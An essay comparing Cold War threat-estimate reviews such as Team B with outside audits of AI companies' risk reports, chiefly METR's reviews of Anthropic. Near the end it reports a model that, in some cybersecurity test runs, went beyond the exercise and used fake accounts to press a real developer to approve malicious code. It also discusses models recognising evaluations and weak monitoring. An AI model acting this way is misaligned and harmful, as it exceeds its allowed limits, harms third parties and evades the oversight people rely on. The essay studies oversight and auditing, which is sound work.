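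Podvig concludes that the Soviet force never had the ability to destroy most of the Minuteman missiles. This goes slightly too far, because his own comparison shows the force barely reaching the level of the American estimates in 1991, ten years later than those estimates had predicted. Still, Soviet priorities don't look like preparation for a first strike. The Soviet Union spent heavily on silos, mobile missiles and electronics that could work after a nuclear explosion, and it dropped a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate. Even Matthias, who blamed the hard-liners for the arms race, wrote that both countries had a first-strike capability by 1983. People can evidently keep believing an exaggerated estimate after its author has lost the argument, or, as in this case, come to believe it even though they opposed him.

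### What would have made the review better

The panel's access to raw evidence was the best feature of the exercise, but it didn't prevent the errors. The CIA's critics and its analysts saw the same data on missile tests, and neither had a direct measurement of where Soviet warheads landed. Better selection of members could have helped more. If the panel had included people who thought the agencies exaggerated the Soviet threat, someone would probably have asked what evidence there was for the secret submarine detector.

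Team B could also have said in advance what evidence would change its mind. It had already forecast 500 bombers, which could be checked. If it had added that a fleet of fewer than 300 by 1981 would count against its view of Soviet aims, officials could have checked this while they were still deciding which weapons to buy. The panel gave no such test for its broader claim about Soviet intentions, and in its reasoning about submarines it treated even missing evidence as a reason for concern.

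Someone then has to check the estimates. The CIA evaluated its own strategic estimates in February 1976 and again in 1989, but nobody was required to publish regular scores for outside panels. The agencies did not revise their figure for the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the upgraded Soviet missiles, until 1985. By then the United States was well into a military build-up that the window of vulnerability had helped justify.

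Later governments repeated some of these mistakes. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former chairman of RAND, concluded that several emerging missile powers could deploy ICBMs within five years, but none did. The commission had said "could", so it was not strictly wrong. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association points out that the 1999 intelligence estimate still put the worst case first. He adds that the government often hires companies to assess foreign weapons that those same companies might win contracts to counter.

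### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies now invite outsiders to check their risk assessments, and METR has done more of this than anyone. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which notes that METR saw the unredacted drafts. For another review in March 2026, Anthropic let METR (2026) read passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

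In May 2026, an outside review by METR (2026) found weaknesses in Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

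METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Team B did almost the reverse, using thin evidence to attack a conclusion. METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see what had changed.

### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) made a longer argument about misaligned models. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably stop much of any harm. It listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believed. It also included a review by Claude, which is hardly an independent reviewer because Anthropic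 built it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

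They agreed because the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that reason will eventually stop applying. Next year's model may be strong enough, and Anthropic will then need to rely on evidence about safeguards and alignment, which METR found inadequate.

The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions. But a reviewer who sees only the company's document has trouble finding what the company overlooked. Suppose a risk assessment contains 40 mistakes, and a reviewer with full access would catch 70 per cent of them, leaving 12. If half of the mistakes leave no trace in the report, the same reviewer working only from the report would catch 14 and miss 26.

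Preparing for a review can also uncover mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a fourth break-in during the company's cybersecurity tests came to light while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. The company's own search had missed it, but having to hand over the transcripts made the company look at them again.

### More access, and more redaction

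Anthropic has since loosened its terms. A Japanese report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, describes Anthropic's 15 October announcement giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic could still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since a good description of how to speed up AI research might help a careless competitor do it. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of what it could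 and couldn't discuss.

Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see, much as RAND's staff in September 1961 could read in a newspaper that the Soviet missile estimate had fallen sharply but could not see the satellite photographs. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reviewer with the same access, chosen by someone else, could at least show whether another team would interpret it the same way.

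On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had said beforehand what would count as a warning, which Team B never did for Soviet aims, yet two well-informed parties could look at the models and still be unsure whether they had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report, perhaps for good reasons, but a reviewer can only check the company against its earlier standard if someone also applies the old threshold.

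Ajeya Cotra thinks the whole field has this problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She worries that people talk about auditing as if the science were more advanced than it is. That seems right about the overall risk of losing control of AI, but METR's discovery of the miscounted survey answer shows that outsiders can already check many smaller claims.

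### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and close personal ties to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

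Team B's members were chosen because they disagreed with the CIA, whereas METR's staff belong to much the same community as Anthropic's. Friendly reviewers are more likely to share the company's assumptions than to imagine a threat that doesn't exist. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in May, October and November, each time with serious reservations. This may be because the models were low-risk, but METR would be more convincing if it said now which findings would make it disagree next time.

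Despite these ties, METR's criticisms of Anthropic's evidence were blunt, specific and embarrassing. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR and can stop inviting it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose its board, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. A request from the trust would have made the choice of reviewer somewhat more independent of the company.

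### Other outside assessments

METR has tried to depend less on one company's questions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. In a later progress report for its supporters, METR (2026) said this deeper access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It also preferred to assess a whole company at regular intervals, rather than one model on the day of its release. This makes sense when companies use some of the most capable models internally before releasing them.

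Outside reviewers have often relied on what AI companies tell them. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an "assurance checklist" of questions, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in the results. A checklist is much better than nothing, because a company that answers falsely takes a risk it could avoid by staying silent, but the answers are still testimony rather than evidence the reviewer has seen. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR later tested OpenAI's internal monitoring directly and found several new weaknesses.

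Government testers can disagree with a company more easily because they don't depend on it for their existence. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses in October.

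They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. One explanation was better training, and the other was that the newer models more often realised they were being evaluated. Only the first would be good news. If Anthropic had published alone, readers might never have learned that the same results supported both explanations.

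### Audits that a company cannot cancel

From 2028 Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls this the first such requirement in any American state. The requirement addresses part of Gyges's complaint, because a developer covered by the law won't be able to end the audits if it dislikes the findings.

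A legal duty doesn't make the auditor independent, though. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do for financial audits, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign auditors instead, or make developers change them every few years. Few people understand these systems, and many of those who do have worked for the developers or know people who work there, so strict rules on personal ties could leave too few auditors.

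The scope of the audit matters even more. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its safety framework, but judging whether those are the right tests is much harder. An auditor who checked only whether RAND's 1956 bomber study followed its stated assumptions would have found careful work, and would have had no reason to ask whether the Soviet Union was really going to build 500 heavy bombers. Auditors in Illinois could avoid this by naming the assumption that each developer's conclusion depends on most, saying what evidence would overturn it, and checking it again in the next year's audit.
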